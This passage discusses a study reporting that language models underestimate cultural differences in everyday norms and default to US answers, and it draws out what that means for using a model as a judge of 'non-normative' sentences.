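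The choice of society would matter more than it seemed to in 2020. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models' estimates with survey ratings of 150 scenarios in 90 societies. The models underestimated the differences between societies by more than half, and for many scenarios they were poor at identifying which societies were stricter. When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to those they gave for the United States.

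If a rerun asked a judge model only whether a sentence was "non-normative", the answers would thus tend to reflect American norms as the model learned them. Naming another society in the prompt would only partly fix this. Eriksson and colleagues found that none of the four models reproduced the surveyed difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, whether prompted in English or Arabic. Researchers who want a rate for Saudi readers would need Saudi raters, both to check the judge and to measure the final result.
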